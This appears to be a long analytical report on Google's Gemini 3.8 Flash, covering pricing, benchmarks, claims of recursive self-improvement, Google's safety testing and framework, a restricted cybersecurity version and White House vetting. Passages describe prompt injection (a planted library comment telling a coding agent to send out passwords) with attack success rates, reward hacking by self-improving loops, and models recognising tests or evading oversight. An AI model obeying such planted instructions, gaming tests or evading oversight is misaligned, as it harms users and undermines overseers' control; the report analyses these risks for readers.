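Google is selling 3.8 Flash at a temporary discount. On 1 January 2027 the price will double to $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Cached input keeps its 90 per cent discount, so its price will double too, and the same usage will cost twice as much. The table shows the effect on the cost of an Index task, with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, for comparison.

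| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task in 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 | $1.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 57 | $0.53 | $0.53 if OpenAI keeps its price |

At medium effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same score as Terra. Gemini is 23 per cent cheaper than Terra during the introductory period and will be 55 per cent more expensive afterwards. Artificial Analysis used the introductory price when it called 3.8 Flash the cheapest model at its level of intelligence.

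Gemini would keep more of its advantage over the large models. On DeepSWE an attempt would cost $4.72 and a success about $6.40, which is about 40 per cent of the $16 for Opus 5. Older rivals were also expensive. In June theanonymousone (2026) shared a Datacurve leaderboard in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, on which GPT-5.5 averaged $7.23 per attempt and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged $21.63. At their pass rates of 67 and 70 per cent, a success cost about $11 with GPT-5.5 and $31 with Fable 5.

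Other companies also sell cheap models that write good code, so Flash is less unusual than Google's comparison with Opus suggests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* lists models' scores and costs on an older test of fixing faults in public software. Opus 5 came first with 97 per cent at $1.29 per task. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4 per cent for 10 cents, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93 per cent for 4 cents. GLM 5.3 Flash, another Chinese model, scored 92 per cent for 2 cents but took more than an hour per task. So many models score above 90 per cent that the test can't show which of them could complete DeepSWE's longer jobs. For routine repairs, though, customers had plenty of cheap alternatives to Google's model.

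Competition also got tougher before the discount was due to end. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had taken over most of the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. Google could still extend the discount.

### A bet on cheap models, or a fallback?

Google's public case for Flash was that customers wanted it. Pichai said that it "hits the sweet spot of performance and cost". That is reasonable, because Google had a billion people using AI Mode, too few chips and a growing number of customers running agents. The company would have wanted a good small model even if 3.5 Pro had come out on time.

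Google's prices make it hard to believe that it always planned to compete with cheap models. In May, when it still expected to ship 3.5 Pro within weeks, it tripled the price of Flash. It halved the price in August, after 3.5 Pro had missed its release date and Bloomberg had reported why. The discount isn't limited to small models, either. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists an introductory price of $2 for input and $10 for output until 30 November, and double that afterwards. Charging half price for the first few months looks like a way to win customers for any new Gemini model, and may have little to do with what Flash costs Google to run.

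Pichai didn't describe Flash as a substitute for a large model. On Alphabet's July earnings call (Alphabet, 2026), Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether Flash was at the right end of the market, given how crowded the cheap end had become. Pichai replied that Google wanted the best models at various prices, including the best frontier models. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident he was that Gemini could stay at the frontier. Pichai said that the next generation would require "much larger base models" and that Google would need Gemini 4 to compete there. He didn't mention 3.5 Pro in that answer, although he had said earlier in the call that it was in testing.

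That answer suggests that by 22 July Google no longer expected much from 3.5 Pro, whether or not it had formally cancelled the model. The later Flash releases were a fallback, and probably a good one. They gave customers better coding within weeks, while Google used its largest training run for Gemini 4. Flash models were also cheap enough for Google to change often and serve widely.

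## Did Google's models help to improve themselves?

Google gave AI agents part of the credit for how quickly it turned Gemini 3.7 Flash into 3.8 Flash. Doshi and Popa wrote that "long-running agentic loops" had sped up the development of both versions of Gemini 3.8. The loops were meant to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models", which means that AI agents repeatedly tested a Gemini model and adjusted it. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, went further in a post on X quoted by Fortune, calling the release "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

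RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Google's later statements about it seem to conflict. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI research, but in November Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

### Why a better coder might speed up AI research

Much of AI research is programming. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to write the code, start a training run, diagnose any crashes, and compare the new model with the old one. If an agent does the programming in an hour instead of a day, the team can try more ideas. Sergey Brin had this in mind in April, when he wrote that Google must turn its models into "primary developers" of code. The Decoder explained that a strong coding agent, combined with AI that handles mathematics and experiments,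 could eventually automate much of what AI researchers and engineers do.

Making programming faster speeds up a whole project by a much smaller factor, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of a project's time and agents make it five times as fast. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 of its original time, so it moves about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would move only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for chips and training runs and decide what the results mean.

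Gemini was already helping to speed up its own training more than a year before 3.8 Flash, though the benefit was small. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses Gemini to propose algorithms and automatically tests them. According to the blog Vibe Agent Making, it found a way to run one of the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. If both figures are right, that multiplication took up only about 5 per cent of the training time.

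Scientists in other fields have met the same limit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had made it easier to come up with ideas than to check them.

### How much do people still do?

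AI companies use the word "self-improvement" for processes that require very different amounts of human work. In the simplest, a researcher chooses an experiment, asks an AI assistant to write code for it, and judges the result. In a supervised loop, people set the goal and the limits, agents repeatedly test and adjust a model, and people decide whether to use the result. A closed cycle would need no people. The AI would choose what to work on, then design and train its successor, which would repeat the process.

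Reporters and executives define recursive self-improvement differently. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used the term for models that keep learning after their release. A month before 3.8 Flash came out, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, gave a much stricter definition at a conference in Berkeley, as 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon said that a model would have to redesign its whole architecture and develop new models by itself, and that current technology was far from this. Sekhon called using models to help design parts of other models a "precursor" and compared it to building the next steam engine with steam engines.

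By Sekhon's definition, Yao's "giant leap" is an exaggeration. Google's wording fits a supervised loop and doesn't imply that people had stopped choosing the goals or approving the results.

### What Google said about the loops

Google had already described agent loops twice in 2026, and Fortune compared those descriptions with the September announcement. In May, Google used the phrase "self-improvement loop" for two agents, one that could build a game while the other played it. That loop improved the game but did not change the agents. In August, Google described three agents that helped to train a robotics model. This loop did improve an AI model, but not one in Gemini's main line. The September announcement was the first of the three to say that the loops had refined the Gemini models themselves.

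Google didn't explain how. A loop of this kind would usually start with an agent giving the model a set of tasks and looking for a pattern in its failures. The agent might find, for example, that the model often does only the first half of a two-part request. It could then write new practice tasks of that type, start a short training run, and test the new version against the old one. If the new version did better, the agent would keep it and look for the next weakness.

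Google's loops may have worked like that, or they may have been much more modest, such as tuning a few settings. The announcement doesn't name the model that ran the loops or say what the agents were allowed to change, how long the loops ran, how many rounds there were or what the staff did. "Recursively" could mean that each improved model took over the work of improving the next, or just that one agent repeated the same steps many times.

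Google also didn't say how much better the loops made the model. In their next sentence, Doshi and Popa attribute the gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations" and name only one, training in cybersecurity. The loops may have been among the others, or they may have mainly saved time.

The agents' own test scores wouldn't show whether the models improved themselves, because a loop that keeps the highest-scoring of many versions will seem to make progress even when it makes none. Suppose an agent produces 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each test score by 2 points. The highest score will on average be almost 4 points too high, so if the agent keeps that version and reports its score, the model will seem to have improved by that much even though its ability hasn't changed. Developers can catch this by testing the chosen version on tasks that the loop never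 used.

### What Google measured in October

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning the whole process of getting from an idea to a better model had not become much faster. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved.

The News International reported that AI did at least about three quarters of the work in 91 per cent of the lab's code changes in September, up from 44 per cent in April. But about 88 per cent of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If both figures cover the same set of changes, at least about 79 per cent of all changes (91 + 88 − 100) were mostly done by AI and also needed a person's repeated help.

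The 88 per cent figure depends heavily on how Google defined an autonomous change. 虎嗅网 explained that a change counted as autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and that 11.9 per cent of changes did. An engineer would therefore count as steering the work whether they typed "carry on" three times or rewrote half the code. A change could also count as autonomous even if a person had thought of it, requested it and corrected it once. The figure is good evidence that agents rarely worked alone, but it doesn't show how much of the engineers' time the agents saved.

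These measurements are the best available evidence on the loops behind 3.8 Flash, although they don't refer to those loops. The code figures run to September, the month of the release. If agents had transformed Google's model development by then, the October report should probably have found a clear speed-up. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, particularly one confined to a single small model.

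### Kavukcuoglu's account in November

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported that Kavukcuoglu also thought it had strengthened Google's position against its competitors. By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

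He was using the term loosely. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, described AI systems that helped researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Faisal noted that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the loop ran by itself. He also said that Google would keep people overseeing the process. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) added that agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. This goes beyond writing code on request, because an agent with its own chips can start experiments. The size of that share isn't in the article's summary.

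Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report can both be true. AI could have been a major factor in Google's progress without speeding it up, if the work was also getting harder. Suppose the easy improvements were running out, and without AI the lab would have slowed to 80 per cent of its old pace. If AI made the researchers 25 per cent more productive, the lab would be back at its old pace (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Google would measure no speed-up, and the head of the lab could truthfully say that AI had made a big difference.

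More frequent releases don't require faster progress either. A company whose models improve by 24 points a year can release two models that each gain 12 points or eight that each gain 3. If agents take over much of the testing and debugging before a launch, the company can release models more often without discovering anything sooner. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to October and November, whereas the code figures in the safety report stop in September.

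The conflicting accounts of Argon are harder to explain. Google's safety report on the model found no significant speed-up, yet the next month Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for a run of models that began with Argon. Outside tests confirm that Argon was an advance. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had brought Gemini closer to the leading models than at any time since February. But they measured the model's performance and could not determine what had caused it to improve.

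Google also had reasons to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview with a financial newspaper. Reporting a large speed-up in a safety report would raise awkward questions about the company's precautions. In the interview, it would reassure Alphabet's investors. Sekhon had called self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending, and had admitted that AI revenue did not yet cover that spending.

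The October report is the more reliable of the two because it is based on measurements and defines what was counted. Kavukcuoglu presumably knows more about the lab than the report contains, but he gave no figure that anyone could check. Together, the two accounts suggest that AI had become very useful to Google's researchers but had not yet visibly changed how fast the lab as a whole advanced.

### The danger, and the doubts

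Many safety researchers worry that such loops could start an "intelligence explosion", in which models improve so quickly that people lose control of them. Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If every round produces half as much progress as the one before, total progress never exceeds twice that of the first round. If every round produces 1.2 times as much, the tenth gain is about five times the first, and gains keep growing until something such as a shortage of chips stops them. A lab might not know which case it was in until several rounds had passed.

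A supervised loop can go wrong even at a much lower speed. An agent that picks new versions by their test scores may pick one that has learned to cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. 虎嗅网 warned that when AI grades itself by a substitute for what people want, it can exploit gaps in the rules while its ability gets worse. If the resulting model then helps to train and test the next one, the fault may spread, and staff are less likely to notice it when the rounds are short.

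Evidence from Anthropic makes the larger worry about self-improvement hard to dismiss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the conclusions of the evaluation group METR, which examined the company's research in October. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz thought that full self-improvement might be less than a year away and would probably "cause everyone to die" if it came that fast.

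That is a frightening forecast to base on one estimate, and readers can't check most of the evidence for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also concerns a company whose coding agents were better than Google's. Still, METR had unusually deep access, and its estimate shows that a lab can speed up noticeably while people are still running it.

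Sceptics reply that today's systems lack the abilities a closed cycle would need. Yang, a critic quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) in August, argued that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is too poor at judging its own results. In this account, Anthropic's developers had AI write more than 80 per cent of their code but had to check it line by line.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Working as agents, the models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. The results were early and covered only one technique, but they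 suggest that agents were much better at carrying out research than at coming up with a new method.

Such results may not hold for long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The sceptics still have a strong case on 3.8 Flash, because nobody at Google described a closed cycle and the company's strategy chief had said a month earlier that the technology was far from one. Their case is weaker against supervised loops, in which agents need only find and fix many small weaknesses.

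虎嗅网 reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. A small model like Flash would probably not count as a breakthrough, so Google could have kept refining it at the same pace.

### How to tell whether the loops mattered

The most direct test would be to build the model twice. Google could start from 3.7 Flash and give two teams the same chips, data and 20 days. One team would use the agent loops, and the other would use only ordinary coding assistants. Google would then test both models on new tasks with the same token limit, because 3.8 Flash's higher scores come partly from doing more work per task.

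If the model made without loops scored 71 per cent on DeepSWE, against 73.7 for 3.8 Flash, the loops would account for 2.7 of the 8.4 points gained since 3.7 Flash, or about a third. A difference that small could easily be due to chance on DeepSWE's usual 452 attempts. If the attempts are independent, Google would need about 2,200 per model for a 2.7-point difference to equal two standard errors. Those attempts would cost only about $5,200 per model at Fortune's figure of $2.36 each. Training a second model would cost far more, but Google could do it at a smaller scale and repeat it several times.

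To find out whether the improvement was recursive, Google would have to change the model that runs the loop. It could have 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash each improve a copy of the same third model, using equal computing power. If 3.8 Flash produced a clearly better model, then improving Flash had also made it better at improving models. If the results were equally good, the loops would be a useful tool for tuning Gemini, but there would be no sign that one round of improvement made the next more effective.

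Counting AI-written code would be easier but would prove much less. *RSI Is the New AGI* charts Anthropic's code output per person rising to eight times its earlier level by 2026, while METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had about doubled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sensibly tracks several measures, including how much the company's researchers use agents, how many experiments they run and how capable the resulting models are. For 3.8 Flash, Google could at least publish a log of the changes the agents proposed, along with how many its staff accepted and how much each change raised the score on tasks the agents had not seen.

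## How was the model checked for safety before release?

Before releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google tested it for everyday safety problems, such as harmful answers. For the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or major cyber attacks, Google relied on its August tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash and on a judgement that the new model was not much more capable in those areas. But Google advertised large gains in coding and cybersecurity.

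### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's policy for these decisions is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, covers the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. It also covers the risks that AI research speeds up faster than society can manage and that a model works against what people want from it (misalignment).

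A critical capability level is the lowest level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if Google had no protections in place. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe, so that Google starts managing some risks earlier. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists this as one of the update's two main changes, along with a higher security standard for misuse risks.

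Google also sets an alert threshold for each critical level. An alert warns that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. The table simplifies the levels and gives the results for 3.7 Flash from Google DeepMind's August model card.

| Risk | Level | Ability that reaches it | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | Helps people with few or moderate resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Not reached |
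| CBRN weapons | Critical | Helps such people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not reached, but alert threshold reached |
| Cyber attacks | Critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not reached, but alert threshold reached |
| Manipulation | Critical | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | Below the alert threshold |
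| Misalignment | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Not reached |
| AI research, acceleration | Critical | Has helped AI progress to accelerate substantially from historical rates | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research, automation | Critical | Can replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Not reached |

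A model that reaches a level can still be released, but Google first has to develop and test safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, watching for misuse and checking who the users are. An internal body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google may consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. That is reasonable for a single release, because withholding the model would prevent little harm. But if every company reasons this way, they all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

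The Framework also recommends how securely to store a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. It uses a security scale based on one from the research organisation RAND, and recommends level 2+ for the critical misuse levels, level 3 for the ability to accelerate AI research, and level 4 for the ability to automate it.

The AI research levels are especially relevant to a model that Google promoted for coding. They cover risky use inside Google as well as public releases, since a model could speed up research even if no customers use it. Google can also judge them by its own pace of progress instead of relying only on tests. This makes the acceleration level hard to manipulate, but it gives poor warning because a model reaches it only after the acceleration has happened.

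In August, Google found that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help. The model card for 3.8 Flash gives no separate result for AI research, although Google said agent loops had refined the model.

### What Google tested and what it inferred

In the August CBRN tests, a few experts got accurate and usable information from 3.7 Flash at every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards some details. For cyber attacks, the card records the alert but not how far below the critical level the model was.

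Gemini 3.7 Flash could also recognise when it was being tested, although it could not get around the test's restrictions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so good results are less reassuring. Outsiders could not read the full evidence at launch because Google DeepMind had only promised to publish its safety report "shortly". It later added a link to the report.

Google DeepMind wrote that its assessments of 3.8 Flash had found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the Framework's risk areas compared with 3.7 Flash. Based on the older model's results, it was confident that 3.8 Flash was "unlikely" to reach any tracked or critical level. This is a weaker statement than its earlier one that 3.7 Flash "did not reach" any of those levels.

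The card doesn't name those assessments or give their results, and the Framework permits a fairly light check at this stage. A later version of a model needs a full assessment only if its abilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, Google considers factors such as the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its severe-risk tests, but it doesn't have to. Google could therefore have judged 3.8 Flash using new cyber and CBRN tests, or using little more than a comparison of benchmark scores.

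Google must compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the previous release. This sensible rule prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a gain of 10 points counts as material and each release gains 6. Comparing each release only with the one before it would never trigger new tests, but under Google's rule the second release would be 12 points above the last assessed version and would meet the first condition.

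In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* also based its safety assessment on tests of another model, Gemini 3 Pro. Because Gemini 3 Pro was more capable, Gemini 3 Flash should be below any threshold that Gemini 3 Pro was below. With 3.8 Flash, Google inferred a stronger model's safety from a weaker one's. This is riskier because it works only if Google knows how much stronger the new model is in the areas that matter.

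Google did test 3.8 Flash itself for ordinary content safety. In automated tests, violations of its safety policies fell by 0.4 percentage points for text and did not change for prompts with images, but they rose by 5.4 points in the test across several languages. Google called this a slight regression, but no other safety measure in the 3.7 and 3.8 cards moved by more than 1.2 points. The card doesn't include the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether violations rose from, say, 2 to 7.4 per cent or from 20 to 25.4. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The model's refusals of harmless requests also rose by 1.1 points.

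Specialists from outside the development team then red teamed the model, which means they tried by hand to get it to produce harmful material. They found that it met Google's launch requirements for child safety and did at least as well as 3.7 Flash under the content policies. They also looked for problems outside those policies and found nothing egregious.

### Large gains, but no material increase?

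Google's publicity gives good reason to doubt its judgement about severe risks. Doshi and Popa reported "significant coding and reasoning gains" in Gemini 3.8 and attributed them partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity. Cyber attacks are one of the Framework's risk areas, and finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Gemini 3.7 Flash had already set off the alert for this area. Google then trained its successor in cybersecurity and released it without reporting a new full assessment, which is the kind of situation the alert is meant to flag.

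Biology scores also rose. In Google DeepMind's launch table, 3.8 Flash scored 56.5 per cent on the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a test of bioinformatics research, compared with 43.5 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 49.4 for Claude Opus 5. On LABBench2, which covers practical biology research, Flash's score rose from 82.1 to 86.2 per cent. These benchmarks test legitimate science, but Google had ruled out the tracked CBRN level for 3.7 Flash partly because the model lacked expert knowledge. If Google does not consider a 13-point gain on hard biology problems a material increase, it should explain why.

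But a model that is much better at programming isn't necessarily much more dangerous. Adding a feature to a web application takes different skills from breaking into a well-defended network, and a model reaches the critical cyber level only if it can help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm. Another test in the Framework is whether a gain could change the decision to accept the risk, while an advertised improvement only has to be one that customers will notice.

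Google's best argument is probably that 3.8 Flash does better partly because it does more work. In its severe-risk tests, Google tries to give a model suitable tools and enough computing power to show what a determined user could achieve with it, so the August tests may already have shown what 3.7 Flash could do with extra work. If so, 3.8 Flash could score much higher in ordinary use without being able to do much that the testers had not seen. Some scores hardly changed, including those Google Cloud published for SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Google also kept its safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, although it had found no capability level that required them.

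The publicity and the safety judgement can both be right. A small model that came so soon after a fully tested one was probably still below the critical levels. The judgement is least convincing for cyber attacks, because the older model had triggered the alert and Google then trained the new one in that field. Google could resolve most of the doubt by publishing both models' scores on the same cyber tests.

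### The restricted version

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the version for approved organisations, has the same core as the public model. Its limits on cybersecurity work are looser because a defender's requests often resemble an attacker's. A hospital's security team may need to know whether a flaw in its records system is real or what a piece of malicious software does, and a model with strict limits may refuse to help with either. Google DeepMind (2026) had already cited this dual use in July, when it limited the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners.

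Organisations get access through the Fairwind Program, which Google launched on the same day as the model. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. The aim is to let them strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit similar abilities. The program had more than 650 partners.

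Under the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must track how those employees use the model and protect accounts with phishing-resistant logins, and they may not share or resell access. They may analyse malware, reverse-engineer software and run authorised attack simulations, but only for defence or academic research.

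These rules are strict, but their success depends on hundreds of organisations supervising their own staff. If each of 650 partners had an independent one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 48 per cent.

Google published mostly defensive results. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2 per cent on the benchmark CyberGym, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 and Google's July model 77.5. CyberGym contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. If Google ran every task once, chance would typically change the gap between two scores by more than a point, so the 0.6-point lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber is weak evidence that 3.8 Flash Cyber is better.

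Doshi and Popa presented the CyberGym score as evidence of "autonomous vulnerability discovery", but in the benchmark's main task the agent has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, which is easier than finding one unaided. Google's internal test matches that claim more closely because the model has to discover flaws, in code written in 20 programming languages. The model succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

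On its first attempt, 3.8 Flash Cyber fixed 47.2 per cent of the security flaws in CWE-Bench, a test run by the company Collinear. A leading model that Google didn't name fixed 47.8 per cent at a significantly higher cost. Both failed on more than half of the flaws, so a security team would still have to check every repair. Google's Chrome team also found that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for flaws in the browser as the best larger commercial models. Google didn't give the number of patches, and 26 against 10 would be much weaker evidence than 260 against 100.

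Trade coverage was favourable but added little evidence. SC Media relied on SiliconANGLE's report. i-SCOOP's *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near-frontier reasoning to a workhorse model* called fast and affordable scanning "exactly what defenders have been missing" and repeated Google's account of the safeguards.

### Hidden instructions

Coding agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which none of the Framework's levels describes. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Coding agents are exposed because the model receives every file and web page it opens as text alongside the user's request. For example, an attacker might add a comment to a software library that a company downloads, instructing the agent to send the company's passwords to an outside address, and an agent with access to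 the files and the internet could do so.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, studied such attacks in a large public competition organised by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports success rates from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool. Even the lowest rate matters for a popular agent, because an attacker who plants 1,000 traps would succeed about five times.

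Attackers succeed even more often when they can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. These got past Opus 4.5's defences 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 63 per cent of the time within 100 attempts. Success rates against competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92 per cent.

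Doshi and Popa wrote that the Gemini 3.8 models had made "a significant leap" in resisting prompt injection, as measured by Gray Swan, but neither they nor the model card gave a figure. Earlier Gemini models did so badly that the new ones could be much better and still be easier to fool than a competitor's. For example, if the attack success rate fell by about three quarters, from 8.5 to 2 per cent, Gemini would still be four times as easy to fool as Opus 4.5 was in the competition.

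A programmer therefore shouldn't rely on the model alone. A harness can limit damage by restricting which files and websites the agent can reach, or by asking the user to approve risky steps. The approval requests that annoyed an early user of Antigravity may have been useful for this reason.

### Did the White House vet the model?

The "mysterious vetting procedure from the White House" that Gizmodo mentioned began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, companies can choose to let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (2026).

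According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the order has officials develop a classified test of cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order forbids using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

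The government had more control in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the June export control order against Anthropic covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6 one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in the article that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. Constantin (2026) described this in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

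Officials went through the White House framework for testing AI models with Google and other companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House had not published it by 10 September, eight days after Google released 3.8 Flash, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

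3.8 Flash would not be exempt just because it is small, since the threshold depends on cyber ability. The exemption for open models doesn't apply either, because Google doesn't release Gemini's weights. The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the model reached it. Google had also agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Officials could have examined 3.8 Flash under that agreement instead.

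A full 30-day review of the finished public model is unlikely, because Google released it only 20 days after 3.7 Flash. The Cyber version is more likely to have had some form of vetting. It beat Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, and the government had intervened in the release of both those models. Google also offered it first to governments and trusted partners, much as the executive order describes. But Google's launch announcements don't mention a government review of either version.

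## Did Google close the coding gap?

By mid-November 2026, Google had nearly closed the gap on independent coding tests. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored about as well as Anthropic's best public models when each worked as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. There is much less evidence that programmers switched to Google's tools.

The coding gap can be measured by test scores, by which models programmers and companies use, or by how many weeks Google takes to match a rival's model. Usage determines who earns the revenue and, if Pichai was right about Google's lack of coding data, who can train the next model well. Google could do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, if it matched every rival model six weeks late, it would catch up with each one, but a customer comparing models would usually still find a better one elsewhere.

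### Four models in seven weeks

Google began the autumn well behind. Fortune reported that in the week Google released 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Gemini model on the Intelligence Index, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, mocked Google on X by writing "gemini who?"

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which is closer than DeepSWE to what a programmer buys because it tests each model in a product such as Claude Code or Codex. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 70 points and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 67.

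In late September, Kavukcuoglu told a conference that Google was close to releasing Gemini 4, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google introduced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September but limited it to approved cybersecurity partners until 13 October. It did the same with the next flagship, Carbon, which it announced on 28 October and opened to the public on 10 November. Neon was public from its first day. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The four include Hydrogen, which is not in the table.

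| Model | Open to the public | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Launch price, input / output | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 73.7% | 19.1% | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 from January 2027 |
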